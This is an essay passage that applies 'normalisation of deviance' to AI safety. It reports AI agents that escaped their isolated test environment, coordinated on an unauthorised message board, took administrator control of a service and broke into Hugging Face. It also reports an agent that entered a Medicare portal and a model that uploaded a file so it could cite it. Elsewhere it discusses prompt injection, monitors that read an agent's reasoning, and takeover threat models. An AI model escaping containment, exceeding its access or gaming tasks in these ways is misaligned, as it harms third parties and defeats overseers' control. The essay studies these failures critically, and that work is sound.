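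The word "deviance" raises a similar problem, because people can't depart from a standard that nobody has set. Barkett and colleagues answer that in a young industry common practice becomes the standard, so conduct that would alarm people in an older industry passes as normal. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, since any common practice might be unrecognised deviance. Holding a company to its own rules is fairer, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke some of its own in 2026.

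### When nobody has attacked yet

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. It concerns products built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, so Rehberger thinks designers should treat a model's output as untrusted. More and more companies instead let that output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they relax and sometimes drop human review altogether. He thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

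The programmer Simon Willison (2025) expressed the same worry in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about Rehberger's essay. He wondered whether anyone would care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

A record without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was for the shuttle. Every launch tested the booster seals, but an AI assistant that has read 10,000 emails has not been tested if none of them contained an attack. Suppose 20 of them did and the assistant resisted every one. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the next attack succeeds would still be about 14%. The company would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to lower the bound to 1%, and that assumes attackers don't learn from their failures.

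Rehberger does not say how many companies reason this way. His argument is most useful for asking whether a particular company is confident because it has withstood attacks that could have succeeded, or only because it has not noticed any.

### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200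 agents used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board |
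| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the board and probing OpenAI's network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal software service had failed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, closed the flaw they had found and let testing resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert, about unusual use of the same service | OpenAI began stopping the test that day |

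The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether any OpenAI data had been affected. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July.

In its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The technical report released the same day uses "could have" instead of "should have".

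No published document suggests that OpenAI changed its rule that these agents should be isolated, but on 27 June its staff let a test continue while agents were breaking that rule. The technical report includes the on-call staff's advice but not their reasons. They may have innocently taken an alert about hacking as a sign that the test was working, since ExploitGym is designed to make agents hack things. The signs of danger at NASA were often ambiguous too.

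A single bad decision isn't normalisation, though, and three missed signs in six weeks may not be either. NASA's reviewers knew that gas was damaging the seals and had formally agreed to accept the damage. At OpenAI, by contrast, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders handling the July incident didn't know it existed. Nobody has shown that the people who let the work continue did so because earlier escapes had been harmless. Of the four mechanisms, structural secrecy fits this history much better than false assurance does.

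The repair on 5 July also resembles what the nurses did in Tucker and Edmondson's study. Staff fixed the fault that had stopped the work and carried on. They took it seriously as a software flaw and reported it to the maker the next day. But rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which was the best clue that the trouble lay in the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. If so, part of the problem was that its staff had no established standard for judging it.

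The decision to resume testing is harder to defend. OpenAI had tested the agents' enclosure beforehand, so its original confidence had some basis besides the lack of escapes. By 7 July, however, it had evidence that agents had got out. It had fixed the flaw they used, but that did not show that they would not look for another way out. NASA's booster manager gave a similar answer about the seal that failed in 1985.

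### Protections that were missing

OpenAI ran ExploitGym without several of the protections it gives its customers. It had a good reason for removing some of them, because testing how dangerous a model could be requires switching off the filters that would make the model refuse to hack.

That reason does not apply to monitoring, because an alert need not change what the model can do. OpenAI has software that reads an agent's written reasoning and alerts staff to worrying plans. The company was already using it on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI has improved its monitors with hindsight from the incident, so that claim may make them look better than they are. OpenAI had not yet applied a useful standard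 to some of its riskiest work, but it does not seem to have lowered a standard in this case.

OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had helped produce the main model and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on. Training had sometimes rewarded this probing because the prohibited method produced the right answer. The company therefore had the data before the breach but had not yet looked for the trend. Alaska Airlines had likewise measured the wear on its screw without tracking it.

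### Who checked OpenAI's account

OpenAI had no obligation to invite METR and Redwood in, and it set the terms. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at its offices for six days in total. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but the account of how staff handled the earlier signs comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

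OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR says it marked every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says it knew it risked discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

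This is weak oversight, as Barkett and colleagues would expect, because an investigator who needs a company's permission has reason to stay on good terms with it. But the oversight did not get weaker. The first visit was planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice to answer their questions and give them more complete data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident, which was outside METR's remit this time.

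### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

In a less damaging incident on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, partly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the breach, which its security team had recorded by 12 August after a review that covered billions of agent runs. It took another four weeks to report the breach to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, which it emailed on 10 September at an address meant for tips from the public.

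Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the second delay occurred because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That aim was reasonable, since a hasty warning can be wrong, but a short warning in August would have let the agency close the flaw while OpenAI kept investigating. Kwon accepted that the company should have given one.

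Australia was still considering whether to introduce a reporting standard for AI incidents, so it is hard to say that OpenAI broke one. But four weeks was slow compared with OpenAI's own conduct that summer. It told a software maker about a flaw the day after its staff discovered the damage, and it told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it found the evidence.

The slower response to a milder incident could be an early sign of normalisation of outcomes, in which small breaches stop seeming urgent. It could also be a sign of overload. OpenAI was searching an enormous number of old runs at the time, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Woods would call a team in that position saturated. An overloaded team should get faster as its backlog clears, while a team that no longer minds small breaches should stay slow. Kwon told the inquiry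 that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), a claim that can be checked against the dates of future breaches and notices.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia's security staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about it for nine days. Warnings can get stuck even in organisations under no commercial pressure to release a model, which is a reason to be cautious about blaming that pressure whenever an AI company misses one.

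### Do the pauses count against the argument?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra, its next model. A company that cared only about speed would be very unlikely to accept these delays.

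They are still weaker evidence against normalisation than they look. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after the Challenger disaster, but its managers later came to accept damage from foam. Almost any organisation will stop after a public disaster, even if it ignores smaller warning signs. A better test is how it responds to a minor event it could explain away.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the company contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. This was a stricter response than in May and June, when agents had also reached the internet without permission and work had continued.

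OpenAI was under close scrutiny at the time of the September pause, with Alabama's attorney general demanding documents and several other states asking it to preserve them. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI could respond firmly to a small warning sign when people were watching. NASA's history raises the question of whether OpenAI will still do so after two quiet years, which nobody can answer yet.

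OpenAI has also written the change into its procedures. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, but the test continued. The new rule would have required a pause if someone had classed that alert as among the most severe. The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, which is the opposite of the shift that Barkett and colleagues describe. But OpenAI still decides which alerts are severe and when it is safe to start again.

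OpenAI had better evidence for restarting in October than a run of uneventful days, because it had run a test that could have gone badly. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported more weaknesses that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

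### What the published reports prove

The companies have also been more open than the argument might suggest. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' report was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Within weeks of the attack, OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

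A company deserves more credit for a disclosure if it could have kept quiet. Hugging Face had announced the breach before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, and had found traces that pointed to OpenAI, so OpenAI's part might well have come out anyway. But Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. That email, though late and poorly addressed, is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's honesty than its polished report on the Hugging Face breach.

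Disclosure doesn't rule out normalisation of outcomes. Countries publish their road deaths every year and go on accepting them. A company could likewise report its hundredth breach as promptly as its first, but no longer treat it as a reason to change anything. So far OpenAI has not behaved like that. It told the Australian inquiry that the share of its computing power used to make models behave as intended had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". It also says its review of past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day. These are the company's own figures, and neither shows how many breaches the spending has prevented.

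### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues admit that the evidence so far is consistent with AI companies either normalising danger or learning under difficult conditions. They suggest using the companies' published safety policies to tell which is happening. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety and make its limits clearer or stricter. If it is normalising danger, its revisions should follow moves by competitors and make the wording more permissive.

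The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, contains a clause that the test might pick up. It allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly announce any adjustment. There is a serious argument for such a clause, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful ones.

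Competition drives a change like this, so by the proposed test it points towards normalisation. But the NASA managers Vaughan studied believed that their standard still protected the crew, whereas a company that relaxes a rule and names its competitors as the reason knows what it is giving up. So does a company that withdraws a promise to pause because its competitors would carry on. Both are deliberately taking a risk, and critics can challenge that decision openly. It may turn into normalisation later if new staff learn the relaxed rule without the reason for it.

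The timing of a policy revision is also poor evidence that competition influenced it, because AI developers release models so often. Suppose competitors release important models at random, once every two weeks on average. A revision made on a randomly chosen day would then have about an 86% chance of falling within four weeks after a release, even if no release had influenced it. Researchers would learn more from whether revisions weaken or strengthen the policy, especially if the people rating the wording didn't know which version came first.

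Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying former employees' accounts, and name Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, who all left OpenAI. They say several such accounts describe standards slipping as release after release went out without visible trouble. This direct testimony deserves weight, since Thiokol's worried engineers turned out to be right. But people who resign over safety are not a fair sample of those who work on it. The Challenger commission had the same problem when it called only the engineers who had opposed the launch.

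Even with NASA's own documents, Vaughan needed over a year to discover that some apparent violations had followed the rules. Anyone judging AI companies from a few reports, most of them written by the companies, could easily make the same mistake about the advice of 27 June. An internal record of how often on-call staff had seen similar alerts before that night, and what they had decided, would help a great deal. If they had let many such tests continue and had come to regard the alerts as routine, that would be normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense. If this was the first alert of its kind, they made a bad decision about something new.

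## What each view recommends for deploying AI safely

The hypothetical hospital now wants to buy an AI agent that reads a patient's record, chooses a drug and a dose, and sends the order to the pharmacy. The ward's log still shows no problems, and nobody has found out whether that is because of the old software, the nurses, lax counting or luck. Advisers would recommend different plans depending on which explanation they favour.

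### Restricting what the agent can do

A safety engineer would list the ward's hazards before looking at the agent's test scores. The agent might order an unsafe dose, write an order in the wrong patient's chart, stop a drug the patient still needs, or fail to order a needed drug. The last error is hard to catch because it leaves nothing on the chart for a nurse to question.

Kroll and colleagues explain that a model can do well on a benchmark while the system around it is unsafe, because the benchmark measures only one component. In one of their examples, the developers of a model that allocated care to high-risk patients used healthcare costs as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients in the United States spend much less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. A drug agent that scores well because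 it matches what doctors usually prescribe might likewise repeat their usual mistakes.

For each hazard, the engineer would follow Leveson's order of priorities.

| Hazard | Eliminate it | Make it less likely | Limit the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders an opioid overdose | Give the agent no means of ordering opioids | Block doses outside a safe range | Keep an antidote on the ward |
| The agent stops a drug the patient needs | Let it suggest stopping a drug but not do so | Make it give a reason that a doctor reads | Alert the nurse when the next dose would have been due |
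| A letter in the record contains hidden instructions to the agent | Keep outside documents away from the agent | Have a clerk enter the relevant facts | Cap the number of orders it can send before someone looks |

The hospital should build these limits into the ordering software because language models don't follow instructions consistently, as Rehberger warned. If the pharmacy's computer rejects every opioid order from the agent's account, the limit holds even when the agent ignores an instruction never to order opioids. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar restriction on a larger scale. The company now thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access.

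The supplier may offer a second copy of the model to review the first one's orders. This is a poor check because the copy is likely to make the same mistakes. Even a different model may not help much if it relies on the same information. Suppose a clerk records the weight of a 154-pound (70-kilogram) patient as 154 kilograms. The agent, a rival company's model and the dose-range software all use the wrong weight and approve more than twice the right dose. A nurse who can see the patient might notice the error. The engineer has to trace where each check gets its information to find out whether two checks are independent.

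This plan makes the agent less useful. If the agent can order only mild painkillers and laxatives, doctors still have to write the difficult orders, and the hospital saves little. The plan also protects patients only from hazards that somebody thought to list.

### Keeping people who can step in

A resilience engineer would pay more attention to the people around the agent. Leveson is a critic of that field, but she gives a clear account of what those people need. She takes three conditions from Rasmussen:

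1. People can tell that a dangerous state, or an early sign of one, exists.
2. They get accurate information about the current state in time to prevent a loss.
3. They have some way to intervene, by reversing the error or moving the system to a safe state.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. the agent raises the dose of an antibiotic that leaves the body through the kidneys, and the next dose is due at 6. The ward meets the first condition if the nurse's screen shows that the agent changed the dose. It meets the second if the night's kidney results reach her before 6. It meets the third if she can hold the dose, restore the earlier order and reach a doctor who can prescribe something else. If any of these is missing, even an excellent nurse may be unable to protect the patient.

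Leveson gives the "undo" button as an example of a way to intervene. Ward staff can undo a drug order until someone gives the drug, but after that they depend on antidotes and close observation. When a patient can safely wait, delaying the first dose therefore gives staff a chance to correct the agent's order. Leveson adds that designers are sometimes so sure a system will correct itself that they leave people no proper way to intervene.

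People also need enough time to check the agent's work. If the agent writes 400 orders a day and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one, the checks take 20 hours. Two pharmacists working eight hours each have only 16 hours, even without lunch or phone calls, so they must either leave 80 orders unchecked or cut the time for each check to 2.4 minutes.

The 18 aviation cases that Woods summarises show two more problems to plan for. Crews could be unsure which person or system had authority over a function, and when the automation was hard to reconfigure, control could pass to them late and abruptly. The ward would face the same difficulty if the agent stopped at 8 a.m. with 60 orders half finished. Woods recommends displays that show what automated systems will do next. On the ward, a list of the orders the agent expects to send in the next hour would let a busy pharmacist postpone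 the routine ones.

To keep their skills, pharmacists could work out the dose for one patient in ten before seeing the agent's choice. This takes extra time, but it also gives those patients a more independent check.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff noticed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then wrote new tests, monitored whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. This is the company's own account, and a hospital has far fewer specialists who could recognise a new kind of failure.

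The plan can also become an excuse for shifting responsibility. Kroll and colleagues warn that many approaches to AI safety shift it onto front-line developers and users. A hospital that names the nurse as its safeguard does the same unless it also gives her time to check orders and protects her when she stops one that turns out to be correct.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Someone worried about normalisation would expect both plans to weaken, with staff widening the agent's permissions after a quiet year and managers cutting the pharmacists' hours. They would want the hospital to commit itself before launch, when nobody can yet cite a good record as a reason to relax.

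Barkett and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages and moving to the next stage only with positive evidence of safety. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. The power to halt should also belong to someone who doesn't answer to the managers pressing for release. The ward could use three stages:

1. The agent writes orders that nobody uses, and reviewers compare them with the doctors' orders.
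2. A pharmacist approves each of the agent's orders before anyone gives the drug.
3. The agent sends low-risk orders without prior approval.

Suppose the hospital will move to the third stage only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 low-risk orders are dangerous. It needs about 3,000 low-risk orders with none dangerous. To allow for one dangerous order, it needs about 4,700, and to allow for two, about 6,300. It should define "dangerous" and decide how many dangerous orders to allow beforehand, because a manager who sees the first one after 2,900 safe orders will be tempted to call it a special case.

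The hospital also needs a rollback rule that defines when the agent must return to an earlier stage. The table shows two possible rules for a ward that reviews its orders in blocks of 2,000 (five days' work).

| True rate of dangerous orders | Average number per block | Chance of rollback if the limit is 4 | Chance of rollback if the limit is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, the most the hospital will tolerate | 2 | 14% | 2% |
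| 2 in 1,000 | 4 | 57% | 21% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 6 | 85% | 55% |

With a limit of 4, the hospital usually notices within two blocks that the danger has doubled, but it also rolls back about once every five weeks when nothing has changed. With a limit of 6, false alarms come about once every ten months, but the hospital may not notice a doubling for weeks. Either limit is defensible, but annoyance at the rollbacks is not a good reason to raise it from 4 to 6.

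Barkett and colleagues also want fresh evidence for each more capable generation of AI, with earlier deployments counting as "precedent rather than proof". When the supplier replaces the model, the ward would return to the first stage. Starting again is practical for errors the hospital will tolerate once in 1,000 orders, because the 3,000 orders needed to check that rate take about a week. For errors it will tolerate only once in 100,000 orders, the hospital would need about 300,000 orders, or two years, and the supplier might replace the model before then. The hospital can't learn from its own record whether these errors are rare enough, so it needs restrictions that rule them out.

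Rules work only if someone learns about the errors. Leveson advises managers to encourage staff to report incidents, and advises against rewarding the best safety record or setting a goal of zero accidents. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA, is a model for this. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes to NASA, which doesn't discipline them and removes their names before anyone studies the reports for patterns. Barkett and colleagues want a similar anonymous, no-fault system for AI. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and escalate them beyond the managers who are under pressure to release.

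A reporting system still depends on who decides what to investigate. In September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unintended ways. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, researchers report a case to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI released six cases with the framework. In one, from October 2025, OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that. Outsiders can learn from such a case even though it apparently hurt nobody, but they heard about it 11 months later, and only because OpenAI chose to tell them.

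The NTSB investigates aviation accidents independently of the industry and the FAA, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues want outside evaluators of AI who don't need a developer's permission or money, unlike the METR and Redwood researchers OpenAI invited in. A hospital can't create such a body alone, but it can refuse to buy an agent unless the contract lets an investigator the hospital chooses read the agent's records after an incident.

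NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI called for common severity levels and reporting thresholds for AI incidents. These would make it harder for a company to play down a breach by choosing its own scale. OpenAI also says such standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release, so on their own they would give outsiders more information but no power to stop anything.

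### Where the plans conflict

Rules fixed in advance leave less room for the judgement that the second plan is meant to protect. Leveson's locked cockpit door, which crews can now override with a code, shows one way to have both. On the ward, a doctor could exceed the dose limit by giving a reason and getting a colleague's agreement, and the hospital would count how often this happened. If doctors override 1 warning in 500, the limit probably works. If they override half, either the limit is wrong or the doctors have stopped reading the warnings, and someone needs to find out which.

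The hospital can also let staff use their judgement only to be more cautious than the rule requires. Any nurse may stop the agent early, but nobody on the ward may keep it at the same stage once it has passed the limit. If the agent is stopped in the middle of a flu outbreak, though, patients may miss drugs they need, so the rule should name a safer way of working, such as a return to pharmacist approval, and the ward should practise it.

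The harder conflict is over savings, because the hospital probably wants the agent so that it can employ fewer people. But a rollback rule doesn't work if the pharmacists who would take over have left. Suppose one extra pharmacist costs £60,000 a year and stops 30 dangerous orders that nobody else would have caught. Preventing each one costs £2,000, which is cheap if even a few would have caused serious injury. If the agent is so good that she stops only three, each costs £20,000 to prevent, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Neither figure includes the value of having her there when the agent fails.

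The right plan for each hazard depends on whether anyone can anticipate the error, whether staff would notice it in time, and whether they could reverse it.

| Error by the agent | Would staff notice in time? | Could they reverse it? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose of an opioid | Perhaps | Only if they act very quickly | The agent can't order opioids |
| Laxative for a patient who doesn't need one | Usually | Yes | Nurses correct it, and auditors check a sample |
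| Antibiotic dose slightly too high for failing kidneys | Rarely | Partly | A separate check that uses laboratory results |
| Kind of error nobody has imagined | Unknown | Unknown | Skilled staff, a slow rollout and a way to stop the agent |

The last row gives the best reason to keep spare staff even when the agent performs well. But that reason would justify any number of pharmacists, so the hospital needs evidence about how many errors they catch.

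### Measurements to make before cutting staff

The easiest measurement to collect is a record of corrections. Whenever a pharmacist or nurse changes one of the agent's orders, the software can save both versions and let them give a reason with one tap. Many corrections show that the ward relies on its staff, but few corrections could mean either that the agent is good or that the staff have stopped looking.

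A second reviewer can help to estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose a pharmacist and an auditor separately check the same 5,000 orders. The pharmacist finds 40 wrong ones and the auditor finds 50, with 20 on both lists. The pharmacist found 20 of the auditor's 50, or 40%. If she found 40% of all wrong orders, there were about 100, and both reviewers missed about 30 of them. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the two people miss errors independently. If the same misleading screen causes both to miss errors, the true number is higher.

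The hospital should also audit what happens to patients, using people who don't report to the ward or the supplier. These auditors would choose charts at random, including those of patients with no reported problem, and judge each order without knowing whether a doctor or the agent wrote it. They would also ask patients how they felt, since staff may never record that a patient was drowsy for an afternoon.

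Finally, the hospital can test whether it needs a particular check by removing it where errors are easy to reverse. Suppose 100 of the ward's 400 daily orders are for drugs such as laxatives, where a single wrong dose carries little risk. A computer randomly assigns half of these orders to the usual pharmacist check and half to no check, and an auditor reviews all 100 the same day. The hospital needs about 2,300 orders in each group, which takes 46 days, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong doses from 1% to 2%. The Swedish breast-screening trial tested reduced human checking in a similar way.

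The result would not justify dropping the check on insulin, where one error can kill. It would also apply only to the version of the agent tested in the trial.

### When a whole society has to adapt

Some writers think society can handle AI much as a hospital can handle a new practice, by trying it, measuring the harm and changing course. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as institutions learned to use them. They expect AI to change the world gradually too, because organisations can only change so fast. Since people disagree so much about the risks, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that it does less damage and society recovers sooner. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because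 this would create single points of failure.

Jamie Bernardi and colleagues make a similar recommendation for a different reason in "Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" (2024). They argue that controlling what AI systems can do becomes harder as more developers learn to build them, so society also has to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread. They group the ways to do this into avoiding, defending against and remedying harmful uses. To reduce the harm from scams that imitate a relative's voice, for example, police could prosecute the sellers of the tools, banks could delay large transfers to new accounts, and a fund could repay victims. The paper applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers.

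The AI researcher Stephen Casper goes further and calls AI safety a never-ending struggle for institutions. He argues that getting AI to do what its operators want would be enough for safety only if the operators were reliably responsible and the wider system caused no catastrophes. He points out that nuclear weapons do what their owners want and still endanger the world. His priorities are government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

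Steven Byrnes, who works on the technical side of AI safety, objected in the comments that society needs technical solutions as well. High-security laboratories were worth inventing, he argued, even though some laboratories still study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. Byrnes thinks AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. To avoid this, he says, people must either never build it, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure developers follow them. Casper replied that he has nothing against technical solutions, but thinks the leading companies give them more attention than they deserve.

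The case for working out those practices beforehand is that some failures may allow no second try. NASA's engineers could test the Parker Solar Probe for heat and radiation on Earth, but its instruments had to work the first time they entered the sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers knew what each instrument should measure and roughly what conditions it would meet. Nobody could write an equally complete specification for an AI that founds and runs a company for years, because it would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of. Nobody could safely test what such systems would do when they first had the chance to take control, either. Improving them gradually might not help, because tests on a system too weak to take control can't show what a stronger one would do.

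One reply, following Leveson, is that engineers need to specify only what an AI must never do. The law already contains a long list of forbidden acts, but it leaves many cases to the courts, and no developer yet knows how to guarantee that a model will obey even a clear prohibition in a situation unlike its training.

Another reply is that if 999 of every 1,000 AI systems behave well, they could watch the other one, much as honest officials watch for corrupt ones. This works if the failures are independent. But copies of one model share their training, so a situation that misleads one could mislead them all.

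Engineers could also make a few simple controls extremely dependable, such as a switch that cuts power to a data centre. They can understand and test a switch far better than the AI it controls. The switch protects people only if they realise in time that they need it and if the AI isn't also running somewhere else. Those are Leveson's first two conditions and part of the third, and a very capable system might make all of them fail.

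A more modest proposal is to make AI succeed 99.99% of the time at narrow tasks. This would be useful, but it would only make AI reliable under stated conditions. A car that almost never fails on a warm, dry indoor track may skid in cold rain. Each further improvement in reliability also tends to cost more than the last, so a company that pays for it may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

Much of this dispute depends on whether dangerous AI will arrive slowly enough for institutions to notice and correct its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is plausible for hospitals, but the software company that He and colleagues studied adopted AI much faster. Hugging Face's recovery from the attack by OpenAI's agents shows that companies can survive some failures of containment, but it is much weaker evidence about more capable agents.

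A country can learn from the first wave of voice scams and repay the victims, so resilience is a good plan for scams even if Byrnes is right about extinction. But it is a poor plan for a failure that leaves nobody able to respond, and restrictions to prevent such a failure could be worthwhile even if it is unlikely.

### Safety cases

If a failure would leave no chance to try again, a developer has to argue that the system is safe before deploying it. Engineers in other industries call this argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the ward, the top claim might be that the agent will not give any patient a fatal dose. Claims about the agent's permissions, the dose limits and the pharmacists would support it, each with its own evidence.

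OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. The company would like these to become full safety cases but calls that an aspiration. It says safety arguments are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is complex in new ways.

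Its guidelines combine parts of all three of the hospital's plans. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include:

- stronger isolated environments, which OpenAI would test by having models try to escape;
- live monitoring that alerts an on-call person and can automatically pause a run;
- limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop;
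- records of agents' actions that nobody can alter later.

The guidelines also say that the software that scores a model during training should not see the model's written reasoning. A model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and the monitors that read its reasoning would then have less evidence of cheating.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI described a wider process in which a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. This resembles the staged approach Barkett and colleagues recommend, but the reviewers OpenAI names are its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

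By December OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were proposing common standards that would require every developer to prove its safeguards adequate before a model passed a set level of capability. OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce them. It suggested measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI used internal code to calculate the scores it published, so outsiders can't verify them.

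A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as paperwork. A reviewer with the power to reject the safety case and no stake in its approval might have caught this.

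A safety case applies to a particular context, so even an excellent one from OpenAI would not cover the ward. The hospital would have to write its own and include the share of the agent's mistakes that its pharmacists catch.
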